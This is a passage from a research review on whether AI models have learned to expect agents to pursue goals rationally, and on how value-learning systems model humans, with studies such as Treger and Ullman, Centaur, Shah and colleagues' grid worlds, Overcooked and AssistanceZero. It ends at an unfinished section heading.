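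## What large pretrained models have learned about agents

Large language models learn by predicting text, which, unlike silent video, often includes statements of what people want. Many newer ones, called *vision-language models*, also accept pictures. Nobody designed these models to reason about agents. If they expect agents to have goals and to take efficient routes to them, they must have learned this from data, as Sutton would predict. Researchers have given them versions of the tests that infants take, along with harder tests about beliefs and choices.

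### Woodward's experiment for vision-language models

The test closest to an infant experiment is in the 2026 version of *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, in which Treger and Ullman also trained small networks with and without a label for animate actors. For the test, they made 100 short videos with an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, and 100 with an inanimate one, such as a ball. In the animate videos, the actor enters from the bottom of the screen and moves to one of two objects at the top. In the inanimate videos, a pendulum pushes the actor towards one of the objects. The screen then turns grey, and the objects reappear with their places swapped.

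The viewer sees two pictures and picks the one more likely to come next. One shows the actor with the same object as before, and the other shows the actor on the same side as before. Treger and Ullman counted the same-object picture as correct for animate actors and the same-side picture as correct for inanimate ones.

Two hundred adults each watched one video. Eight models from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude) answered the question for all 200 videos, using up to ten still frames from each.

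| Viewer | Animate actors | Inanimate actors | Difference that animacy made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |

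The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much more often, in percentage points, the viewer expected an animate actor to follow the object than an inanimate actor. A model that always picked the same side would get every inanimate video right without distinguishing between the actors, but it would score 0 in this column.

The four stronger models distinguished between the two kinds of actor, and the other four did not. The −12 for Gemini 3.1 Flash is small enough to be chance. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ reliably from the adults in either condition.

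GPT-5.2 predicted at least as often as adults did that girls and dogs would follow their object, but it predicted the same of inanimate actors in 42% of videos. Either it attributed goals too freely or it failed to work out what the pendulum would do. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about inanimate actors more often than adults were, but it predicted that animate actors would return to the same side in 63% of videos. One of the first networks trained on BIB made a similar mistake. Animacy did affect Opus's predictions, since it predicted that 37% of animate actors would follow the object and only 6% of inanimate ones, but it gave more weight to places than adults do.

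All eight models could recognise which actors were animate, with an average accuracy of 98%. But five of them scored between 35% and 53% on the animate videos, so they had trouble predicting what an agent would do, not recognising one.

The "correct" answers are a debatable measure of understanding. The actor makes only one approach before the swap, which fits the goal of reaching the object and the goal of reaching the place equally well. A viewer therefore has to choose by how likely each goal seemed beforehand (P(goal) in Bayes' rule). The untrained three-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study seemed to give objects and places about equal weight, and a quarter of Treger and Ullman's adults chose the place. Qwen 3.5 Plus's score of 85% therefore means that it favours objects more consistently than adults do, not that it understands agents better.

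Only the videos of inanimate actors contain a pendulum, so a model could distinguish the two kinds of video by whether something pushed the actor rather than by whether the actor is animate. Testing the models on videos of a dog pushed by a pendulum, or of a ball that starts moving by itself, would show which cue they rely on.

Newer models have since replaced all eight, and there seem to be no published results for them. Among the eight, three of the four companies' older models performed at chance and their newer ones made a clear distinction, so the low scores are poor evidence of a lasting limit. But even the successful models needed far more data than an infant. Treger and Ullman point out that developers train such models on up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and billions of captioned images. The results are therefore evidence about whether a general method can learn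 to attribute goals, but much weaker evidence about whether it can do so from an infant's experience.

### Inferring costs and rewards from pictures

Understanding what an agent wants includes knowing how much it values things, as well as which object it is after. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, asked models to judge this from pictures of an astronaut's path across several kinds of terrain to collect care packages. A detour around one terrain suggests that the astronaut finds it hard to cross, and a hard journey to one package suggests that the astronaut values that package. Ten-month-olds also seem to infer value from effort.

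The models dated from 2023 and early 2024 and included GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. Their answers agreed little with people's. The regression coefficients measuring this agreement ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for the costs. For the rewards, the highest was 0.39, from Claude 3 Opus.

In another task, one agent in a grid tried to reach a star while a second agent moved boxes around to help or hinder it. People agreed closely about whether the second agent was helping or hindering, with a coefficient of 0.93 between individuals and the group. The best model scored 0.19. Claude 3 Opus scored −0.25, so its answers tended slightly towards the opposite of what people thought.

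Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that weak basic vision accounts for part of the poor performance. The same models often failed to count the boxes in the grid, although there were never more than three. The researchers expect that more realistic pictures of people would help. *BabyVision* (2026) found that newer models were still substantially worse than people at early visual skills such as tracking things and telling fine details apart. A model that misreads the picture may fail a test of reasoning about goals even if it would reason correctly from an accurate description.

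Later models seem to have improved at this kind of problem, although the studies measured agreement with people in different ways. In Ying and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 matched people's judgements of the terrain slightly better than a system with a built-in planner did.

### Which abilities improve with size

If large models learn about agents simply because they have more data and capacity, bigger models should understand agents better. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested this on 230 models with 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The questions covered 12 abilities, which the researchers ordered by when children acquire them, following the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget.

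| Ability | People | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what others want | 82% | 85% | 88% | Larger gain |
| Using tools | 92% | 97% | 98% | Larger gain |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% | Smaller gain |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88% | 53% | 57% | Smaller gain |
| Seeing what others see | 92% | 43% | 55% | Loss |

Li, Gao and colleagues classed nine abilities as early or basic, and seven of these improved significantly less with model size than the advanced abilities did. Larger models were worse at judging what someone else could see. The researchers suggest that models are biased towards their own viewpoint and that this bias grows with size. They conclude that scaling alone does not produce core knowledge.

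For agents, though, their data suggest nearly the opposite. Piaget's order puts understanding intentions among the last abilities to develop, but Woodward and Gergely found signs of it within the first year, and Spelke counts it as core knowledge. Models are therefore good at the ability closest to the rational-agent prior, and larger models are better at it. Their weaknesses concern objects, space and other people's viewpoints.

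This pattern has exceptions. QVQ-72B, an open model from the Qwen series, scored 83% on working out what others see but only 31% on understanding what they want. Several other open models had similar results, so training evidently matters as well as size.

High scores can also come from shortcuts. To detect these, the researchers altered the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the right answer became wrong, and left the wording unchanged. People did about equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. The experiment cannot show how much shortcuts contribute to the scores for any one ability, including understanding goals, because it had at most 45 pairs spread across all the abilities.

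Some failures may occur because a model doesn't use knowledge it has. Giving the models a short description of the relevant concept before each question raised their accuracy by more than 6%, the largest improvement from any prompt. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage over similar models without the extra reasoning.

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, three of the same researchers argue that current models are unreliable because they acquired complex abilities without the simple ones that support them in children (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025). They do not think the architecture of these networks prevents them from learning core knowledge, and they propose teaching it with large amounts of artificial training data about basic concepts. This position also falls between Spelke's and Sutton's, since designers decide what the network should know and the network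 learns it from examples.

### Beliefs, desires and costs in stories

Most research on how language models understand people has used written stories about false beliefs. The psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone intending it. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by showing that trivial changes to such stories made the models fail. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on established tests of theory of mind.

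*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests are a poor way to decide the matter. Psychologists designed them to rule out the simple cues a child might use, but a language model may pass in other ways, such as by having seen similar stories. Muchovej and colleagues instead looked for a single causal model of how mental states lead to actions, which is what makes theory of mind a theory. Someone with such a model should apply it to unfamiliar situations and use it to both predict and explain actions.

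In their first stories, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. If Jason dislikes oranges and believes the box holds only oranges, he should walk to the basket. Otherwise he should stay at the box. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and likes, and compared its predictions with those of several simple programs.

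GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of the program that combined beliefs, desires and effort. They matched less well with versions that left some of these out, including one that always chose the nearer container. In written stories, GPT-4o's answers therefore seem to follow the efficiency expectation, which is that people take the option requiring less effort unless they have a reason not to. The test was fairly easy, because the box was the right answer in 85% of cases.

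The second set of stories had the same logic with different details. The character was at a film festival and could see a film that started in 5 minutes or one that started in 90, so film genres replaced the fruit and waiting replaced walking. A single causal model would give matching answers for both sets of stories, so the correlation between the two sets of answers should be close to 1. The table shows the correlations for GPT-4o.

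| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

The lowest figure is for desires, which are what a value learner most needs to infer.

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's explanations fitted its own predictions. An inverse planner's always do, because it derives its explanations from its predictions. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions and found that the results did not match the mental states it inferred. They then tried a more lenient test, checking whether GPT-4o would predict a walk to the basket from someone with the belief it had used to explain that walk. It often did, but not as reliably as it would if its explanations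 and predictions came from a single model of the mind.

GPT-4o may therefore have learned many local regularities about what people do and why, without a single principle that connects them. That would be weaker than the core system Spelke describes. But the researchers tested only one model, in November 2024, and they accept that a later model could develop a theory of mind.

More recently, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, gave vision-language models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, six tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had taken in Colombia, Canada and Germany. One task used stories about what people believe and feel. Larger models were generally more accurate. On the stories, their errors were most like those of abler children, while the smallest models' errors were most like those of less able children, who were often younger.

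So models improve with size somewhat as children do with age, at least in which wrong answers they choose. The comparison does not show whether a model that answers like an able ten-year-old has the single causal model that GPT-4o lacked, because it did not check predictions against explanations.

### How rational the models expect people to be

A model can expect people to pursue their goals and still be wrong about how well they do it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 9,831 problems from Bourgin and colleagues' dataset, each a choice between gambles, and asked what a person would choose. They compared the answers with people's actual choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average.

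People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 but with people's choices at only 0.61. The other models also followed the rule more closely than people did, and the more capable models generally followed it most closely. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

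Without step-by-step reasoning, the models matched neither people nor the rule very well. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the odds altogether.

In Bourgin and colleagues' study, a network with no prior knowledge of gambling had an average squared error of 0.039 after training on about 100 of the problems. The lowest error of any language model was 0.114. The two studies tested different selections of problems, and the language models had no training on these data, but they evidently learned less about this kind of choice from training on much of the internet than they would have from a hundred examples.

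"Rational" here means choosing the option that pays more on average. Someone who dislikes risk may sensibly prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, even though the gamble averages $50. GPT-4o's errors could therefore come from overestimating how reliably people pursue what they want, or from misjudging how they feel about risk. In inverse planning terms, either β or the reward function could be wrong, and one cannot tell which from predictions of this kind.

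Liu, Geng and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Each model judged which of two choices was better evidence that someone liked a particular candy. For example, taking one candy when two others were available together suggests a stronger preference than taking it when it was the only option. The researchers combined the answers into a ranking of 47 choices and compared it with rankings by people in an earlier experiment.

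GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings and 0.95 with the ranking of an ideal observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal observer's. Both people and GPT-4o thus interpret people as nearly rational, even though people often do not choose that way.

This suggests that the prior the models learned is the set of assumptions people make about one another, which describe actual behaviour only roughly. One reason Liu, Geng and colleagues offer is that authors and editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the text that models learn from. The study is limited because it did not test how people would predict choices in the same gambles, though earlier research suggests that they too would have expected others to be less swayed by risk than they are.

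Liu, Geng and colleagues describe the models' view of people as consistent between prediction and interpretation, whereas Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions and interpretations were inconsistent with each other. Both studies tested GPT-4o, but the results may differ because of how it answered. The consistent results came from step-by-step reasoning, and without it GPT-4o's ranking of the candy choices had a correlation of only 0.65 with people's. Muchovej and colleagues measured the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to each short answer, apparently without letting it reason first. If this is the explanation, the model can work out what a rational person would do when it reasons step by step, but it does not apply the same idea automatically, unlike Spelke's core systems, which run without deliberate thought.

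Newer studies mostly examine the choices models make for themselves, which are indirect evidence about what models expect of people. However, GPT-4o's own choices between gambles followed the rule almost as closely (0.90) as its predictions did (0.94). *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning makes models more likely to choose the option with the highest value, with little of the usual human aversion to losses. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

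According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models' choices are consistent with maximising a stable set of values, but the models reach those choices by a different mechanism from people. The paper warns that matching choices do not by themselves show that humans and models used the same process. None of these results settles whether current models still overestimate how rational people are.

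### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

If models learn from text how people describe each other rather than how they act, data on behaviour might correct them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Centaur*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They converted 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict what each person did next. They left the original network unchanged and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of its size. They trained it only on errors in predicting people's choices, not the wording of the instructions.

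Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the choices made by people whose data were left out of its training. Llama without the extra training assigned about 56%, and the specialised models psychologists had built for the experiments assigned about 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did better in some experiments unlike those in its training data. One used a story about magic carpets instead of the familiar one about spaceships, and another offered three options where similar training experiments had offered two. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had kept all logic experiments out of Centaur's training.

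In a further test, Centaur predicted how another player would act in simple economic games. It was right 64% of the time when that player was a person and 35% of the time when that player was an artificial agent with similar overall statistics. People show the same gap. Centaur's expectations of other players are therefore about humans and do not extend to every agent, whereas infants expect even circles and boxes to act efficiently.

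Critics doubt that Centaur learned how people think. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the instructions in some of its tasks. They told the model to choose option A, as Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes. A person who understood the instruction would have done so every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that were correct in the original task. When Liu and Ding removed the instructions, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did. But it did best with the original instructions, so it had not ignored them completely.

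*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in the order of a person's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left button five times will often press it again, and a model can learn this without any information about what the buttons do. Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it was not given the earlier choices.

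Other cognitive scientists objected, noting that Centaur can recall more digits and react faster than people can (Science, 2025). Some still thought the collected data would be valuable.

The criticism matters for the rational-agent prior because a record of habits and a model of goals predict the same behaviour until circumstances change. Telling Centaur to choose option A can distinguish between them, as removing the rectangle does in the circle experiment. The instruction changes only the person's goal, and Centaur mostly predicted the same choices as before.

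Centaur shows that fine-tuning on behavioural data can improve a language model's predictions of people, but not that the improvement came from a better understanding of how goals lead to actions. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning corrected the tendency, which Liu, Geng and colleagues found in language models, to assume that people are more rational than they are.

### Remembering the tests

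A language model may have been trained on descriptions of a test before taking it. Psychologists have written about Woodward's experiment since 1998, and a model that recognised the design could repeat the finding that infants expect the hand to follow the toy. Treger and Ullman's videos were new, but a model could still recognise the idea behind them. But GPT-4o was presumably trained on much of the same literature as its successors and still scored 35% on the animate videos, so that training was evidently not enough on its own.

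Contamination is less likely for other tests. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues argue that a model could hardly have memorised the answers to the astronaut problems, because the original researchers stored them in separate files that someone would have to match with the pictures. Liu, Geng and colleagues broke the ranking of 47 choices into 1,081 pairwise comparisons and shuffled the colours of the candies and the order of the options, so a model trained on the original study would have had little to copy from it.

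Familiarity could still help in a more general way. The stories about fruit in boxes and baskets resemble the classic false-belief stories, in which someone looks for an object in one of two containers. GPT-4o matched the full model of beliefs, desires and costs more closely in those stories than in the logically identical ones about films. The researchers suggest instead that GPT-4o has more difficulty treating waiting as a cost than treating walking as one. Testing the film stories with a walk between cinemas, and the fruit stories with a wait, would help separate the two explanations.

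### Learning from descriptions or from behaviour

A model that passes a test absent from its training data may still have learned what to expect of agents from people's explanations of each other. Its training text also contains some records of behaviour without explanations, such as conversations and the moves of chess games, so the effects of the two sources are hard to separate.

The best evidence that descriptions matter comes from a version of the candy experiment in which the options were electric shocks. People found these choices harder to interpret, and their rankings departed further from those of an ideal observer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's but at most 0.74 with an ideal observer's. Where people's interpretations differed from the rational ones, the model's were closer to people's. A model that learned from human explanations would have reason to share human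 errors, while one that had worked out for itself that agents act rationally would have no obvious reason to. However, Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest only that models and people may share some rules of thumb.

The results count against the claim that engineers must write the rational-agent prior by hand. The best models attribute goals to icons on a screen about as readily as adults do, and GPT-4o took account of costs in simple stories, though nobody programmed either ability. But the results only weakly support the claim that a general method can discover the prior by observation, because people who already had it wrote most of the training text. The models have also learned how rational people think others are, which is a drawback in a system that has to learn what people want, because people overestimate how rational others are.

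To measure how much language models learn from explanations of actions, researchers could train two models on the same amount of text, after removing from one set every sentence that explains an action by a goal, belief or desire. If the model trained without these sentences still expected agents to pursue lasting goals efficiently, it would have learned this from accounts of what people did. Removing the explanations would be difficult, because everyday verbs such as "search", "chase" and "hide" already imply a goal.

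## Predictions for systems that learn human values, and their tests

A system that learns what people want needs a *human model*, a way to predict how someone with particular values would behave. In an inverse planner, the planner is the human model. Designers can write a human model by hand, train one on records of behaviour, or combine the two. For these systems, the dispute about the rational-agent prior becomes a question of which kind of human model best recovers people's values.

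### What each side predicts

Supporters of built-in structure have made two predictions about machines in general. Spelke, like Lake and colleagues, expects a learner that starts with the right assumptions to need less data. Stojnić and colleagues expect algorithms that predict clicks and likes directly to adapt poorly to new situations. If they are right, a value learner with an explicit planner should infer someone's preferences from a few observations, and those inferences should still hold in an unfamiliar place. It also follows, though these researchers do not say so, that a learner without a planner should mistake surface regularities in behavior for values. For example, it might conclude that someone who always walks down a certain street likes the street. ToMnet-G's trouble with unfamiliar trials in AGENT fits these predictions, though AGENT tests expectations about simple shapes.

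The argument of Sutton's essay implies that human models learned from data will overtake hand-written ones as the data grow, though the essay does not discuss value learners. The advantage should be largest where people make systematic errors, because more data cannot correct an assumption fixed in the program. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) expect learned models of human drivers to overtake hand-written ones eventually, given enough of the right data.

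Most of these predictions are compatible, since one side means scarce data and the other plentiful data. The two sides disagree about whether a learner with plenty of behavioural data, but no assumption about rationality, would recover people's values. In theory it could not, because behaviour alone fits many different sets of values. Experiments can show how strong an assumption is needed and whether someone has to write it by hand.

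### A detour past a bakery

Clara walks to work every morning. Five minutes from home she comes to a corner, where she can go straight on or take a slightly longer route past a bakery. On 88% of mornings she takes the longer route and buys a pastry.

A planner that assumes efficiency treats the extra walk as something Clara accepts to get a pastry. If the walk subtracts 0.5 units of value and β is 4, the Boltzmann formula gives the bakery route a probability of 88% when it is better for her by 0.5 overall. The planner therefore infers that a pastry is worth 1 to her, and a machine built to help Clara would get her more pastries. This works only if the programmers listed pastries among the things she might want. If the office were her only possible goal, the longer route would be a mistake, and the formula could not account for her choices because, for any positive β, it predicts that she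 would make that mistake less than half the time.

A behaviour predictor, such as a network trained on records of Clara's walks, learns that she takes the longer route 88% of the time. This is correct, but it doesn't establish what she wants. Designers have to add an assumption about how her behaviour relates to her wants before a machine can act on the prediction. The obvious assumption, that people want what they usually do, also leads to more pastries.

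A learner that models temptation can consider another explanation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one that allows for *hyperbolic discounting*. An agent that discounts this way divides the value of each outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the agent's impatience. It may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change its mind and take the $100 on day 30.

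Suppose Clara gets 6 units of enjoyment from the pastry one minute after the corner, but loses 12 to regret when she reaches the office four minutes later. If k is 1 and she measures delays in minutes, the bakery route is worth 6/2 − 12/6 − 0.5 = 0.5 to her at the corner. If she had to commit to a route five minutes earlier, before leaving home, the bakery route would be worth 6/7 − 12/11 − 0.5/6, or about −0.3. The table compares this Clara with one who simply likes pastries and does not discount.

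| | Clara likes pastries | Clara gives in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the pastry | 1 | 6 |
| Regret at the office | 0 | −12 |
| Extra walk | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total without discounting | 0.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the bakery route when choosing at the corner | 88% | 88% |
| Takes the bakery route when choosing at home | 88% | 22% |

Records of what Clara does at the corner fit both explanations equally well, however many mornings they cover. Records of choices she made at home would tell the explanations apart, but a network trained on both kinds of choice could predict her as well as anyone could without learning which kind reflects her values. It could learn that a tempted Clara takes the bakery route 88% of the time when she chooses at the corner and 22% when she chooses at home. She might be ignoring her regrets at the corner, or forgetting at home how much she enjoys pastries.

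Evans and colleagues' program treats the undiscounted values as what the agent wants and the discounting as a bias. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It seems reasonable, but it came from the programmers rather than the data. Evans and colleagues give the example of a daily smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking well without identifying what the person values.

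They tested their program on a small map with a vegetarian café and two donut shops. One simulated agent takes the shortest path towards the café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A detour can therefore be a sign of self-control, and Clara might be taking her longer route to avoid something on the shorter one that tempts her more than a bakery.

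In another case, the agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café visit as random error. People also explain such behaviour by temptation. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the two agents' routes, after earlier episodes in which the agent had seemed to prefer the café. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the agent had given in to temptation or had avoided it.

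A program that models the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that models only temptation might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

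Even a program built to expect the right bias has to model its details correctly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the example of buying a gym membership. At first, the agent prefers to buy it and exercise, but its preferences change with time, and buying it without exercising is worse than never buying it. The programmer has to choose among several models of how such an agent plans, which differ in whether the agent foresees its change of mind.

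### Learning biases in grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from simulated demonstrators on a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly, two were hyperbolic discounters like those on the donut map, one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that its moves would work, and one underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

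Each method received 8,000 records of behaviour and inferred the rewards behind them. The researchers then had a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned. The table averages the results over the six steady demonstrators and the six noisy ones.

| Human model | Steady | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
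| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the biases from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts out rational, then learns the biases | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns the biases with no rational start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact hand-written planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The two networks that learned the biases with the help of known rewards or a rational start did better on average than those that assumed either kind of rationality, as Sutton's side would predict. But for steady demonstrators, the exact planner did better than any network, even though most of those demonstrators were biased. The researchers therefore concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. The results for noisy demonstrators complicate this conclusion, because the exact planner scored only 9% when an otherwise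 perfect demonstrator made random errors. Over all twelve demonstrators, those two networks did better than the exact planner.

The network with no rational start shows that a method can predict behavior well without recovering the rewards behind it. The researchers also tested how well each method predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves on new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. This network was 72% accurate, compared with 64% for the network with the rational start and 26% for the exact planner. The planner scored low partly because several moves are often equally good, and planning does not determine which one the demonstrator will take. The order was reversed for recovering the rewards, where the exact planner earned 98% of the maximum and the network with no rational start earned about 3%.

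So the learner needed some assumption of rationality when it knew none of the rewards, but the researchers didn't have to build that assumption into the network's design. They supplied it by first training the network to imitate 7,000 simulated perfect planners, much as Bourgin and colleagues gave a network a theory of gambling. Later training could revise it. However, all the demonstrators were simulated and each had one consistent bias, whereas a real person may plan well in one area of life and badly in another.

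### Predicting another driver

Swamy and colleagues compared a hand-written human model with a learned one more directly. In their simulation, a robot car is in the middle of three lanes, behind trucks that block the middle and right lanes. Its best move is to merge left in front of a car whose simulated human driver will slow down to make room.

One robot modeled the driver as pursuing several aims, such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and making progress, and had to learn only how much the driver cared about each. The other used a neural network to predict the driver's actions without assuming that the driver had aims. Both had already learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road.

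Without more data, the robot that assumed the driver had aims expected the driver to avoid a collision, so it merged. The robot without this assumption waited for the driver to pass. More data did not help it, even data it collected itself, because it never tried to merge and so never saw the driver make room. It caught up only when the researchers gave it recordings of a robot that already drove well, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the first robot.

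This supports the predictions about few observations and new situations, but under ideal conditions, because the simulated driver planned exactly as the first robot assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways, for instance by making it short-sighted or prone to panic. The robot that assumed the driver had aims still tended to do better, especially with little data. It also usually did better when trained with the original driver and tested with a changed one.

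But some of its success was luck. When the driver was aggressive, the robot wrongly expected the driver to slow down and merged anyway. Merging earned more in the long run than waiting, but the robot could not have known this because it planned only a few steps ahead. The experiment measured how well the robot drove, and a robot can drive well while misunderstanding the driver.

### Cooperating in Overcooked

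If people depart from rationality in ways that matter, a machine that overestimates their rationality should work badly with them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook.

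A chess player who expects perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistake. But when two cooks work together, one cook's mistake hurts both, and it does more harm if the other was counting on that cook to do the right thing.

The researchers trained some agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others in a varied population of artificial partners. They trained a third kind with a network that had learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games in each of five kitchens. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the imitating network scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where the network imitated people poorly.

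The self-play agents had developed rigid habits and played as if their partners shared them. In one kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the other. Agents trained with the human model used both pots.

A learned human model can still be unsafe to rely on. Carroll and colleagues also gave a near-optimal planner a model of its partner. The planner cooperated well when the model was exact, but when the model was an imitation trained on different recordings from the same group of people, it got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse than a planner that expected a perfect partner.

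These results count against expecting people to be perfect, which is a much stronger assumption than the rational-agent prior. The self-play agents expected a partner with the same habits and skill as themselves, and none of the agents expected a partner who follows the Boltzmann formula. The agents also didn't have to work out what their partners wanted, because the goal of making soup was already known.

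*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a pool of artificial partners ignored this preference and added onions to the player's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends training agents with partners who have a variety of preferences, including some that earn fewer points. An agent trained this way learns from its partners that people may want different things.

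### Building a house without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the machine does have to infer a goal. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the AI assistant cannot see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. In this kind of problem, called an *assistance game*, both players have the same goal, but only the person knows it at the start.

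AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the finished house and the person's next action. A search procedure then uses these predictions to plan what to build. A standard reinforcement-learning method had to learn to infer the goal and act on it at the same time. Its best version built 7% of the house and reduced a simulated person's work from 200 actions to 191. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the work to 158.

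Separating the goal from the plan therefore helped a lot, which favours general built-in structure. But the network learned how to infer goals from actions instead of being given a rule for it. It trained on simulated games in which the researchers knew the blueprint, much as Schwarzer and colleagues' network trained on behaviour paired with known rewards.

The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models for this role. Two were planners trained to build efficiently, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated people, using recordings of 18 building sessions by five participants. The other three combined these approaches, searching for efficient plans but favouring actions that were likely under the imitation model. In the table, prediction error measures how badly a model predicts real people building alone.

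| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planned, second version | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitated, best version | 1.89 | 41% |
| Mixed, version chosen for later tests | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planners were much faster than people and predicted them badly. The imitators predicted people best one action at a time, but their small errors accumulated, so they built too slowly. The mixed models came close to people on both measures. Giving planning more weight in a mixed model made it build faster but predict people less well.

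Assistants trained with the mixed models did best overall, and those trained with the planners did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues see this as evidence against modelling people as rational, or even as Boltzmann-rational. However, they tested the assistants with the same eight simulated people. Three of these were mixed models, which may have favoured assistants trained with similar partners.

With real people, the researchers tested only an assistant trained with a mixed model. Sixteen participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Participants were impressed that the mixed-model assistant learned from corrections. If they removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

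This experiment supports a position between the two sides. With 18 sessions of data, an imitator behaved like a person over a whole game only when it had a planner, and without the recordings the planner did not behave like a person at all. Sutton's argument would suggest that an imitator with thousands of sessions could do without the planner, but the study did not test this.

### How far a wrong human model distorts values

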